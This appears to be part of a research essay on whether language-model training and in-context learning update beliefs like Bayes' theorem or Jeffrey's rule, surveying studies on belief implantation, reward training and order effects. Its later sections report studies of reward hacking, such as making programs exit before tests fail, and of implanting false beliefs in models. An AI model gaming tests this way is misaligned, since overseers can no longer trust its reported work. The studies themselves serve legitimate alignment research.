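This partly deals with Garber's worry about repeated glimpses. If the kernel stays fixed, ten of these steps on one example take a credence from 0.5 to about 0.91, whereas ten applications of the fixed ratio take it to 0.993. But the steps never shrink to zero, so enough copies of one sentence will bring the credence arbitrarily close to 1, and ten copies of one witness's statement have the same effect as identical statements from ten independent witnesses.

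### When training on a soft label agrees with Jeffrey's rule

A trainer can also use a soft label q, such as 0.7 for "yes", which makes the error in the formula q − p(x). Each step then moves the credence toward q, and the credence stops changing when it equals q. If η K(x, x) stays below 4, the credence never overshoots q. Repeated training on a soft label therefore brings the credence in the trained proposition to q, as Jeffrey's rule does in a single update.

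A gradient step on a proposition E also changes the network's credence in another proposition A, through the kernel K. Each step changes the log-odds of A and E in the ratio K(A, E) to K(E, E), so if the kernel stays fixed, the total changes have that ratio too. Jeffrey's rule implies its own ratio. The comparison of the two ratios below is a new calculation, not a published result.

Under Jeffrey's rule, P(A) changes by P(A | E) − P(A | not E) for each unit of change in P(E). That difference equals Cov(A, E)/Var(E), where Cov(A, E) = P(A and E) − P(A)P(E) and Var(E) = P(E)(1 − P(E)). A small change in the log-odds of any proposition is its change in probability divided by its variance. Converting both sides to log-odds cancels Var(E) and leaves Cov(A, E)/Var(A). To first order, then, training agrees with Jeffrey's rule exactly when

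K(A, E)/K(E, E) = Cov(A, E)/Var(A)

For the commuter, whose credences were 0.24 in snow, 0.20 in a late train and 0.16 in both, the right-hand side is 0.112/0.16 = 0.7. Suppose that a network starts with her credences and has exactly this kernel ratio, and that the ratio never changes. A trainer then raises its credence in snow with soft labels:

| Credence in snow | Late train, by Jeffrey's rule | Late train, with a fixed kernel |
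|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (start) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.93 |

Jeffrey's rule can't raise the credence in a late train above 2/3, its probability given snow, but updates with the fixed kernel can. These updates would keep matching Jeffrey's rule only if the kernel changed with the credences.

This happens for an idealised learner that stores one adjustable score for each specific possibility (snow and late, snow and on time, and so on) and takes natural gradient steps, which measure distance by how much the probabilities change instead of how much the scores do. Its kernel is proportional to Cov(A, E)/(Var(A)Var(E)), which meets the condition for every pair of propositions. Training it on a soft label, in very small steps, moves all its credences in a straight line towards the ones Jeffrey's rule would give. Ordinary gradient steps on the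 same four scores don't do this. At the commuter's starting credences, they change the credence that the train is late by 0.92 for each unit of change in the credence that it snowed, instead of 0.7.

A language model has no such table of possibilities, and nothing in the training procedure enforces the condition. It might hold approximately for some propositions, because a network trained on a lot of text about snow and delays may use some of the same internal features for both. The easiest case to check is a proposition and its negation, where the ratio has to be −1. "Did it snow?" and "Was there no snow?" share the word "snow". If their kernel is positive, a training step that makes the network more likely to answer yes to the first will also make it more likely to answer yes to the second.

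### Partial trust in a definite observation

A gradient step and Jeffrey's rule both avoid certainty, but Richardson (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, argues that they do so in different ways. His framework separates the content of an observation from the learner's confidence in it, meaning how far she lets it change her beliefs. Confidence ranges from none, where she ignores the observation, to full, where she adopts it so completely that learning it again changes nothing.

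By this standard, Jeffrey's rule is a full-confidence update. The woman who sees the cloth by candlelight completely replaces her old credences in the three colours with new probabilities. In a training step, by contrast, the observation is definite ("the answer to x is y"), but the network adopts it only in part. Taking more steps on the same example amounts to more confidence. Training on a soft label until the credence stops changing therefore amounts to full confidence in a probabilistic observation, which is why it resembles Jeffrey's rule.

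Confidence can be measured as a fraction of the way to full adoption or on an additive scale, like a number of training steps. Going halfway and then half the remaining distance covers three quarters of the way, so the fractions don't simply add. If s is the fraction, −log(1 − s) is additive, and Richardson proves that this is the only conversion between the two scales, apart from the choice of units.

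He then considers learners who follow the gradient of a loss, and finds that Bayesian learning is the special case where the loss is linear in the credences. Give each possibility w a penalty V(w), and let the loss be the average penalty, ΣP(w)V(w). A learner who reduces this loss in the natural geometry, with confidence β, ends up with credences proportional to

P(w) × exp(−β V(w))

If V(w) is the negative logarithm of the probability of some report given w, then β = 1 gives Bayes' theorem. The update then works like virtual evidence, with β setting its strength. If the commuter hears a scraping sound that is three times as likely after snow as without it, she multiplies her odds on snow by 3 with β = 1 and by 9 with β = 2.

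Log-loss isn't linear in the credences, but Richardson shows that for a single event and a learner with the natural geometry, the logarithmic and linear losses produce the same series of credences at different speeds. An actual network also has the wrong kernel, so its credences can depart from that series.

Richardson leaves open how much confidence an observation deserves. Ordinary training sets this mostly by accident, because every example gets the same learning rate and a sentence that appears fifty times in the data gets fifty times as many steps as one that appears once. The right confidence can also depend on more than accuracy. In his example, the trainers of a program that screens job applications might put little confidence in even perfectly accurate records of past hiring decisions, because they don't want the program to repeat those decisions.

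### Measuring the spread in language models

With more than two possible answers, the step formula needs one more factor. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the change in the log-probabilities of all the answers to x′, after a step on (x, y), as

−η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

plus terms of order η². G is the predicted distribution minus the target. K is now a matrix, with an entry for each pair of possible outputs. A adjusts for the fact that probabilities sum to 1, so that raising one answer lowers the rest. In a small network trained to read handwritten digits, the effects followed visual similarity. Training on 4s and 9s, which look alike, left the network giving images of each some extra probability of being the other.

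Ren and Sutherland then fine-tuned language models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 questions with preferred answers. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability of various responses to 500 of the questions. The trained answer became steadily more probable. The probabilities of its rephrasings, of the answer that human raters had liked less, and even of an unrelated English sentence rose slightly at first and then fell. As the network got better at predicting the trained answer, its error shrank, which weakened the upward pull on similar text. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the alternatives then became less probable. The probability of the trained answer with its words shuffled, which hardly resembles normal English, fell from the start.

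Fine-tuning kept raising the probability that the model would answer a question with the preferred answer to a different question in the training set. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why fine-tuning can increase some kinds of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with facts that belong to another. These are probabilities of text, so they don't directly show what happened to the model's credences in propositions. They do show that similarity in the kernel can come from phrasing alone, and similar phrasing is no evidence that an answer is true.

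Training a model against one answer can also lower the probability of another. Suppose a model gives Canberra 0.80, Sydney 0.15 and Melbourne 0.05 as the capital of Australia. Conditioning on the answer not being Melbourne would divide Melbourne's share in proportion, giving Canberra 0.84 and Sydney 0.16. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of Melbourne, with a learning rate of 1 applied directly to the three scores, gives Canberra 0.90, Sydney 0.09 and Melbourne 0.01. Sydney falls from 0.15 to 0.09 even though the evidence was only against Melbourne. This violates rigidity, which requires the odds between Canberra and Sydney to stay the same.

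Ren and Sutherland found that penalising a response can shift probability towards the wording that was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. They observed it in preference tuning, where the trainer rewards one response and penalises another. Nearly all the responses they tracked became less probable, including the rewarded one, while the log-probability of the model's most likely wording rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The effect is strongest when the penalised response was already improbable. They reduced it by first training the model on both responses, which made the penalised response more probable before the penalty was applied.

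An overseer can measure the kernel K once and reuse it only if it stays stable enough. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that in the digit network the similarity between examples remained relatively stable while the error term changed. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that the kernel hardly changes in very wide networks with small learning rates. For fine-tuned language models, it notes support only for the weaker claim that the *relative* influence of one example on others is roughly stable. Even a stable kernel would only make the spread of a change predictable, and it could guarantee that the spread is wrong, as in the example of the commuter's late train.

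### The order of the training data

Suppose a network with a credence of 0.5 trains on "yes" and then on "no" for the same question, with η K(x, x) again equal to 1. The first step adds 0.5 to its log-odds, which raises the credence to 0.62. The error is larger at the second step, which subtracts 0.62 from the log-odds and leaves the credence at 0.47. In the opposite order, the credence ends at 0.53. The later label has slightly more effect, whereas two pieces of virtual evidence of equal and opposite strength would cancel exactly. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the credence ends within 0.0003 of 0.5, about a hundredth of the previous discrepancy.

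The same scaling holds in general. If a network takes one step of size η on each of two data sources, the difference between the weights after the order A, B and after B, A is approximately

η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where g is the gradient of the loss on a source and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, tested whether this difference could be read from trained language models. Comparing two models trained on the same data in opposite orders, he could tell which was which in 92 per cent of cases across four models, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The differences in output were concentrated on a few tokens. In a 4-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight of the ten tokens with the largest predicted effect removed a median of 32 per cent of the gap in loss between the two orders.

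These experiments used at most a few steps of plain gradient descent, and Sweeney found that the trace fades with further training. His earlier work suggests that order matters more with AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models that keeps running averages of past gradients. With AdamW, the effect of reordering is proportional to η instead of η². Longer-lasting traces may also exist. According to Sweeney, *Fresh in memory* (2025) showed that probes on a model's activations can distinguish facts the model learned early in fine-tuning from facts it learned late.

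*The Order Is The Message* (2026) points out that the order of training examples doesn't affect the final solution if the loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere and has no separate valleys. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the order can determine which solution training reaches. Even with a convex loss, order stops mattering only if training continues until it settles. The loss in the yes-and-no example above is convex, but a single pass through the two labels still favours the later one. Putting both labels in one batch removes this effect because their errors cancel. In Richardson's framework, this counts as observing the labels simultaneously, so they have no order.

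### Does training sample from a Bayesian posterior?

Training as a whole can approximate Bayes' theorem even when a single step departs from it. According to a well-known hypothesis, training behaves like drawing a set of weights at random from a Bayesian posterior whose prior is the distribution of an untrained network's random weights. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) gave this idea some mathematical support by showing how to set the learning rate and batch size of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes each step on a small random batch of data, so that the weights it passes through approximately follow the posterior.

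Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the hypothesis on networks trained in the ordinary way. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on the same yes/no classification task, each from a different random start, until it made no errors on the training set. They then counted how often each pattern of answers appeared on a separate test set, and estimated its Bayesian probability, which is how often it would appear among random, untrained networks that happened to fit the training data. The two frequencies agreed closely for several types of network, although the Bayesian probabilities of different patterns varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. They concluded that networks generalise well mainly because most random weights produce simple functions, and that SGD adds only second-order effects.

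Even if this is right, it doesn't make any one network's credences Bayesian. Suppose the data leave two hypotheses open. The first has a posterior probability of 0.7 and predicts that the next answer is yes, and the second has 0.3 and predicts no. A Bayesian has a credence of 0.7 in yes. A network sampled from the posterior follows one hypothesis or the other, so it may be nearly certain of either answer. The 0.7 appears only as the proportion of networks that favor yes across many training runs, and a developer usually has only one run.

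Later work has also weakened the hypothesis. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think the strong version is "likely false" for real networks. A variant of SGD with added noise samples from the posterior in principle, but would take unrealistically long. They also show in a simple model that ordinary SGD gets the probabilities wrong within a basin, a region of weights from which training leads to the same low-loss area. They propose instead that SGD's chance of ending up in a given basin is roughly proportional to that basin's share of the prior.

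Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous material. In their model SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to some power. It differs from the true posterior because SGD can't easily reach some good solutions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also derives a tempered posterior, assuming that steps and batches are small and that the gradient noise varies slowly with the weights. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies weights that already fit the data perfectly. He finds that noise moves them towards regions where more directions leave the fit unchanged, which a Bayesian posterior also favours as data accumulate. But he assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, and he hasn't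 proved that the process converges to the limit he describes.

The most direct recent test is by Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. They used small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and estimated the test accuracy of a typical random network that fits all the training data. With a uniform prior over the weights, this is what a posterior sample would achieve. For their basic network on handwritten digits, they found:

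| Training examples | Random network that fits the data | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap usually shrank as the data grew, though for a deeper network on the same digits it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. Pakman and colleagues argue that this reconciles earlier experiments that seemed to conflict, because those against the hypothesis used very little data, much less than those in favour. I find that plausible, but 13.5 points is still a large difference, and their networks are very different from a language model. The hypothesis is more useful for explaining why trained networks favour simple functions than for predicting how a particular credence will change.

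### Does training work like a market?

Logical induction suggests another comparison, in which the parts of a network may resemble traders and training may enrich those that predict well. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, prove a limited version of this by showing that any standard network of a simple type can be written as a market with one agent per layer. Each agent bids for the right to transform the current state, then sells the result to the next agent.

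The proof covers how a network computes an answer, but not how it learns. In the proof, only agents whose parameters match those of the trained network receive money, so the proof assumes the result of training. The market's own learning rule transfers wealth between agents, whereas gradient descent changes all the parameters together. An agent that knows the price of its output can use the chain rule to work out what to pay for its inputs, much as backpropagation computes gradients, which suggests a link between the two. But the goods in this market are internal states, and their prices aren't credences in anything.

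A better reason to connect training with logical induction is that gradient descent does have a guarantee against being outperformed, at least for convex losses. Suppose that a learner predicts, sees the answer and takes a gradient step, for T rounds. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of some fixed set of weights u, chosen with hindsight. If g is the gradient at the current weights θ, a step changes the squared distance from u by

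−2η g·(θ − u) + η² |g|²

Convexity ensures that the learner's excess loss in that round is at most g·(θ − u). A large excess loss therefore brings the weights closer to u, which can't continue indefinitely because the squared distance can't fall below zero. Adding up the rounds gives

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + η G² T/2

where D is the initial distance from u and G is the length of the largest gradient. The best choice of η makes the right-hand side D G √T. If D is 10 and G is 1, the average regret is at most 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million.

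An observer can check this bound after any stated number of rounds, unlike the logical induction criterion. But the bound protects the learner only against much weaker opponents. For example, if the answers alternate between yes and no, a learner with only one adjustable number, which must give the same credence every day, stays near 0.5. Its regret is close to zero because no fixed credence would do better over the whole sequence. A trader who buys on odd days and sells on even days still makes about 50 cents a day from it. A logical inductor's prices would eventually have to follow the pattern.

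Giving the learner separate numbers for odd and even days would defeat that trader, but not one that exploited a different pattern. The logical induction criterion covers every pattern that an efficient program can exploit, including patterns in the learner's own mistakes, whereas the regret bound covers only those that some fixed setting of the weights can express.

For a neural network even the weaker guarantee is uncertain, because its proof assumes convexity. The guarantee applies if the kernel stays exactly fixed, because the log-odds are then linear in the weights, which makes the log-loss convex in them. The closer the kernel is to fixed, the more firmly the guarantee holds, but the less the kernel can adapt in the way that agreement with Jeffrey's rule would require. The guarantee also assumes that the learner keeps updating. Once training stops, a bettor who finds a kind of question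 that the network consistently misjudges can keep winning bets on it.

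## How fine-tuning spreads, or fails to spread, a change of belief

A fine-tuning run takes thousands of gradient steps, and nobody can follow a large model's kernel through all of them. For two kinds of fine-tuning, we can instead calculate the probabilities that training would reach if it worked perfectly, then compare them with virtual evidence and Jeffrey's rule. We have no such formula for a claim that a model learns from ordinary text, so researchers train the model on the claim and then ask it about the claim's consequences.

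### Reward training as virtual evidence

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes texts, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Taken to its limit, this would leave a model that writes only the highest-scoring text. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let π₀(x) be the original probability of a text x, π(x) the new probability, r(x) the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

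average reward − β D(π‖π₀)

where the average is over texts from the new model and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible π is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, take logarithms, solve for r(x), and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

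β log Z − β D(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only if π equals π*.

For any two texts, the formula multiplies the old odds by exp(difference in reward / β), so it acts as virtual evidence. If a model answers yes with probability 0.2 and no with probability 0.8, the reward for yes is higher by 1, and β is 0.5, the likelihood ratio is exp(2), or about 7.4. The odds go from 1:4 to about 1.85:1, so the new probability of yes is about 0.65. If β were 0.1, it would be above 0.999, because a lighter penalty makes the evidence stronger. Unlike the evidence in a single gradient step, this evidence has a strength that doesn't depend on how probable the answer already was.

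A likelihood ratio can be applied to a different prior, as it was for the second person looking at the candlelit cloth. *Logit Grafting* similarly takes the difference that fine-tuning made to a small model's token scores and adds it to a larger model's scores. The result is again the optimum of a penalised reward problem. The addition changed only 4 to 13 per cent of the generated tokens, mostly where the next token was uncertain. One would expect this from a likelihood ratio, since a ratio of 7.4 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.88 but raises 0.001 only to 0.007.

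Korbak and colleagues treat the reward as evidence about which texts score best under the reward function, which isn't evidence that those texts are true. If raters prefer flattery to accuracy, the formula raises the odds of a flattering falsehood. The formula also covers only what the model writes. A model might learn to answer yes to one question 65 per cent of the time while its answers to related questions stay the same.

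The update is rigid if the reward depends only on the answer. Such a reward multiplies the probability of every "yes" text by one factor and that of every "no" text by another, so the relative probabilities within each group stay the same. A reward that also favours long explanations changes those relative probabilities, so the update is not rigid.

Real training may not reach the optimum, and the network may be unable to represent it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that an explicit penalty on the divergence often gives much the same result as stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold. It says the formal result probably doesn't hold for early stopping, but that such results are only suggestive of practice anyway. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't explain why reward in actual training runs rises roughly in proportion to the square root of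 the divergence.

### Training to a required frequency

A trainer can fix the result instead of the strength. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, give the example of a model whose texts should all be about sports, with half of them mentioning a female character. Among the distributions that meet these requirements, they choose the one with the smallest divergence from the original model. It multiplies each text's original probability by

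exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …)

and rescales. Here φ₁(x) is 1 if the text has the first feature and 0 if it doesn't, and so on, and the λs are numbers chosen to make the frequencies come out right. (A requirement of 100 per cent needs an infinite λ, which a large one can approximate.)

With one feature, this is Jeffrey's rule. If one story in five mentions a female character and the target is one in two, every story that mentions one becomes 2.5 times as probable and every other story 0.625 times as probable. The relative probabilities of stories within each group stay the same, which is rigidity. The result must match Jeffrey's rule because that rule makes the smallest change that gives a partition its new probabilities.

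A reward therefore sets a likelihood ratio, while a required frequency sets a new credence. If a model starts at 40 per cent, the 4:1 ratio that brought the first model to 50 per cent would bring it to 73 per cent, whereas a frequency target would still bring it to 50.

Imposing several targets at once also removes the order effect in Demski's example, where setting B to 0.6 and then A to 0.6 pushed B up to 0.615. Khalifa and colleagues rely on a theorem that the closest distribution meeting all the targets is unique. For A and B, that distribution assigns 0.407 to both being true, 0.193 to each being true alone and 0.207 to neither, so A and B each have a probability of exactly 0.6. But a model can write about women in half of its sports stories without believing that half of all athletes are women.

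### Implanting a claim

Someone who trains a model to believe a claim usually wants its credences in the claim's consequences to change too, and rigidity determines by how much. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.05 that cakes are normally baked at 450°F (the correct temperature is about 350°F). Its credence that bakery ovens wear out quickly is 0.9 given that claim and 0.1 given its negation, which makes it 0.14 overall. If training raises the model's credence in the claim to 0.95, its credence about ovens should rise to 0.86. Its credences about matters unrelated to baking should not change.

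In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, including the one about cakes, in the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that presupposed the claim, and the researchers trained Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web documents. For comparison, they tried persuasive instructions in the prompt and a form of knowledge editing, which alters selected weights directly.

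They then set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven, drafting safety rules for a bakery, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They used a second model to judge whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. Both the documents and the prompts usually changed these answers, except for the most absurd claims. The effects could extend to distant topics. For example, a model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law also changed its estimate of the chance of finding exoplanets.

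When another model argued against the claim, prompted models often gave it up, while document-trained models mostly defended it. But even document training didn't always produce a single credence. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Jeffrey's rule takes one new probability for the claim as input, and here the two tests give different ones.

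One side experiment helps show what kind of update is involved. It kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts were used to generate them. More variety hardly affected answers to direct questions about the claim but greatly strengthened the claim's effect on answers to indirect ones. Under Jeffrey's rule, with the claim and its negation as the partition, two copies of a model that reach the same credence in the claim must agree about its consequences. A defender of the rule could reply that varied documents mention more of the consequences, so the two copies didn't train on the same thing. That seems likely, but then the documents spread the belief, and the model's old conditional credences contribute less.

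In the other, they edited the documents to make the people and institutions in them look more or less trustworthy, and found no strong effect. The edits would have considerably affected the beliefs of a reader who conditioned on "a source of this kind says so".

### Edits, and facts learned in one direction

The editing method, AlphaEdit, treats a matrix of weights as a store of keys and values. The key is the network's activation at the end of the subject ("the capital of France"), and the edit links it to a new value ("Rome"). Slocum and colleagues broke each false story into single-sentence claims and edited the model on each one. The edits often installed one aspect of the story without the rest, and adding more rewordings of each claim didn't reliably help. This was a hard test for a method designed for short facts, because a long subject phrase mixes other information into the key.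 Still, where an edit changes the model's credence in a claim but not in its consequences, the model's conditional credences have changed, which violates rigidity.

The best-known failure of this sort is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. Models that they fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" couldn't then answer questions that needed "B is A", although models could work out the reverse when the statement was in the prompt. So a model could have a high credence in the reverse given the statement, train on the statement, and still have a low credence in the reverse. This is a very direct violation of rigidity. But the experiments used models of that time and text that gave each fact in only one direction, so they don't show that the strongest models of 2026 have the same weakness. Training on documents that state a fact both ways should avoid it.

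### Spreading too far

Training can also change credences that should stay the same. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models whether various things were real or fictional and recorded the probability of "real". The score was the average probability for real things minus the average for invented ones, such as the "Ondari River", so a perfect model would score 1. Training on documents about a single false fact lowered the score from 0.938 to 0.620.

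A false claim about baking does not make an unheard-of river more likely to exist. Defenders of conditioning could reply, as usual, that the model learned something broader, perhaps that strange-sounding things in its training text tend to be real. But they would have to say in advance which other credences this broader lesson should change.

Slocum and colleagues noticed a milder kind of spillover. Fine-tuned models sometimes brought up the implanted story in answer to questions only distantly related to it. When asked what *false* thing they had recently learned, they gave this story about as often as when asked what *true* thing they had learned. The story had become more prominent, but that doesn't imply it had become more credible. Mixing in ordinary web text and starting each synthetic document with a fixed marker each reduced the effect.

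Sutradhar and Roger mainly wanted to avoid a separate training run for every claim. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. Then they put facts the model had never trained on in the tag and counted how often it acted on them without citing the prompt. The rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The training spread a way of treating claims rather than any particular belief. However, the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the model gave them up under challenge more readily than a model trained on the single fact being tested.

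### Neighbouring facts

A belief's neighbours may also affect how well it survives. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 2,000 facts with an average of 7.8 related facts each. For example, the neighbours of the fact that a certain mathematician was vice-president of a learned society include other facts about his career. Their consistency score multiplies the share of correct answers on the main question by the geometric mean of the shares on its neighbours. A model that always answers the main question correctly, but answers its two neighbours correctly 90 and 40 per cent of the time, scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

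The study concentrated on questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. In a pilot with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy on 995 of these questions fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent when the prompt contained misleading material. In the main tests, where other speakers in the prompt pushed towards a wrong answer, the same model lost 17.6 per cent of its accuracy on the facts with the highest consistency scores and 28.8 per cent on those with the lowest. Giving the same answer 30 times is therefore weak evidence that a model will stick to it.

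Xu and colleagues also taught a model 100 facts that it had got wrong:

| Training method | Accuracy | Average accuracy with misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings of the question and answer | 92.4% | 30.9% |
| Questions based on supporting evidence | 85.4% | 33.4% |
| Matching the answers given without added text | 93.0% | 60.6% |

Xu and colleagues developed the last method. A frozen copy of the model answers each question without any added text, and the model in training learns to give the same answers after related or irrelevant text. This makes the answer more stable, but Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether learning that answer changed the model's answers about the neighbours. They acknowledge that the same method could protect a false belief against correction.

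### What an implanted belief does to later training

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an implanted belief that passed tests like those of Slocum and colleagues but still failed to guide later training. The paper studies reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before any test can fail. Models that learn to do this can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Telling them in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable largely prevents this wider bad behavior.

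Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of hacking, applied this view to related tasks and defended it in debate. But the documents increased misalignment once the model had learned to hack on a set of 103 coding problems. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, while hacking models that had never seen the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

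The documents did work when the association was new. After training on documents that linked hacking with particular ethical stances, models that learned to hack adopted those stances. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, likewise found that two models with identical later fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had trained on first. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add an association more predictably than they can override one. In terms of credences, the documents meant to override the link between hacking and bad behaviour should have lowered the model's probability of bad behaviour given hacking, and training it to hack should then have done little harm. The analogy is loose, because a tendency to misbehave isn't a credence, but it is a reason not to predict the effects of training from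 a model's stated beliefs.

Other work on behaviour also finds that the spread depends heavily on the examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up a chance to act unethically, in dilemmas much like those in their test. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22 to 15 per cent, but transcripts that included the assistant's ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3 per cent. Transcripts in which the *user* faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice did as well on the test as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and did better on a broader audit. However, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training frequently fails to carry over, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only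 a narrow range of situations.

### Which findings bear on rigidity

A proper test of rigidity requires the model's conditional credences from before training, and hardly any of these experiments recorded them. The prompted models in Slocum and colleagues' experiment come closest to providing them, because they show what the model infers with its original weights when given the claim.

| Finding | Rigidity | Reason |
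|---|---|---|
| Frequency targets for a partition, and rewards that depend only on the answer | Agrees | True of the ideal optimum by construction |
| Plausible implanted claims change answers about their consequences | Agrees in direction | Prompted models mostly drew the same consequences, but nobody compared the sizes of the changes |
| More varied documents affect the consequences more than the claim | Contradicts, unless the documents taught the consequences directly | The new credence in the claim should settle the rest |
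| Edits and one-directional training leave consequences behind | Contradicts | Credences conditional on the claim have changed |
| One false fact blurs the line between real and invented things | Contradicts | Irrelevant credences have moved |
| Consistent neighbours make an answer more stable | Doesn't test it | Nobody measured the neighbours after training |
| Training on hacking or ethical advice changes other behaviour | Doesn't test it | The measurements are of conduct, not credences |

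## How text in the context moves credences

Adding text to a prompt changes a language model's predictions without changing its weights. For the probabilities the model assigns to strings, this change is conditioning by definition. But researchers measure the model's credences about the world by adding a question that the model did not write, so whether those credences follow Bayes' theorem is an empirical question.

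### Strings and propositions

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a news report changes a model's credence that a bridge is closed. She asks "Is the bridge closed?" on its own, then again after the report. Bayes' theorem relates the two answers through the probability of the report if the bridge is closed and its probability if the bridge is open. She can also get those two probabilities from the model, by measuring how likely the report's text is after "The bridge is closed" and after "The bridge is open". But these four probabilities come from different strings, none of which is the beginning of another. Next-token prediction guarantees only that a string's probability is consistent with those of its own continuations. The model could therefore give almost any combination of the four and still define a coherent distribution over text.

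The question itself can also be evidence. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to two reports, and would answer yes with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. A researcher who adds the question to both gets an average of 0.5. But if the question is four times as likely to follow the first report as the second in ordinary text, the model's probability of yes given the question, without knowing which report came before it, is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The figures differ because the researcher adds the question regardless of the report, whereas people writing ordinary text ask it more often when they have some reason to.

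A reader can be certain of the words in a sentence but unsure what they mean. *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (2025) proposes averaging over the propositions the sentence might express, weighted by the probability of each interpretation. For example, "the bridge is closed" might have a 0.7 chance of meaning closed to all traffic and a 0.3 chance of meaning closed to lorries. If a bus will be late with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, the credence in a late bus should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. This average has the form of Jeffrey's rule, even though the reader is certain of the words.

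### Does the order of the evidence matter?

The simplest experiments use data with a known right answer, such as a list of coin tosses. The order of the tosses should not affect their joint probability, a property called exchangeability. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless series of tosses as exchangeable makes the same predictions as a Bayesian who is unsure of the coin's bias and conditions on each toss. Such a predictor must also give the next toss and the toss 25 places later the same probability of heads, since swapping them doesn't change the joint probability.

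Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this last requirement on models of the time, from Llama 2 to GPT-4. They gave each model 50 tosses and repeatedly had it generate 25 or 100 more. With 25 extra tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100, they fell outside it more often.

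With other data, models failed even over short stretches. After 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed within the next 50. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a list showing whether each of 80 invented patients had a symptom and whether they had a disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

They relied mainly on short stretches because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each toss has a 22 per cent chance of having done so within 25 tosses, and a 63 per cent chance within 100. (The next section deals with how models drift when they condition on their own output.)

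Falck and colleagues call their requirement the martingale property, but it is stricter than the property Skyrms and Demski defend. A model's present probability that the 150th toss lands heads automatically equals its expectation of its later probability for that same toss, because both come from one distribution over strings. The experiment instead compares the model's probabilities for different tosses. A model that conditions perfectly could still fail this test because it expects the coin to change, or because the lists of heads and tails in its training text tend to even out. So the failures show that the models had the wrong expectations about coins and patients, not that they broke the rules of conditioning.

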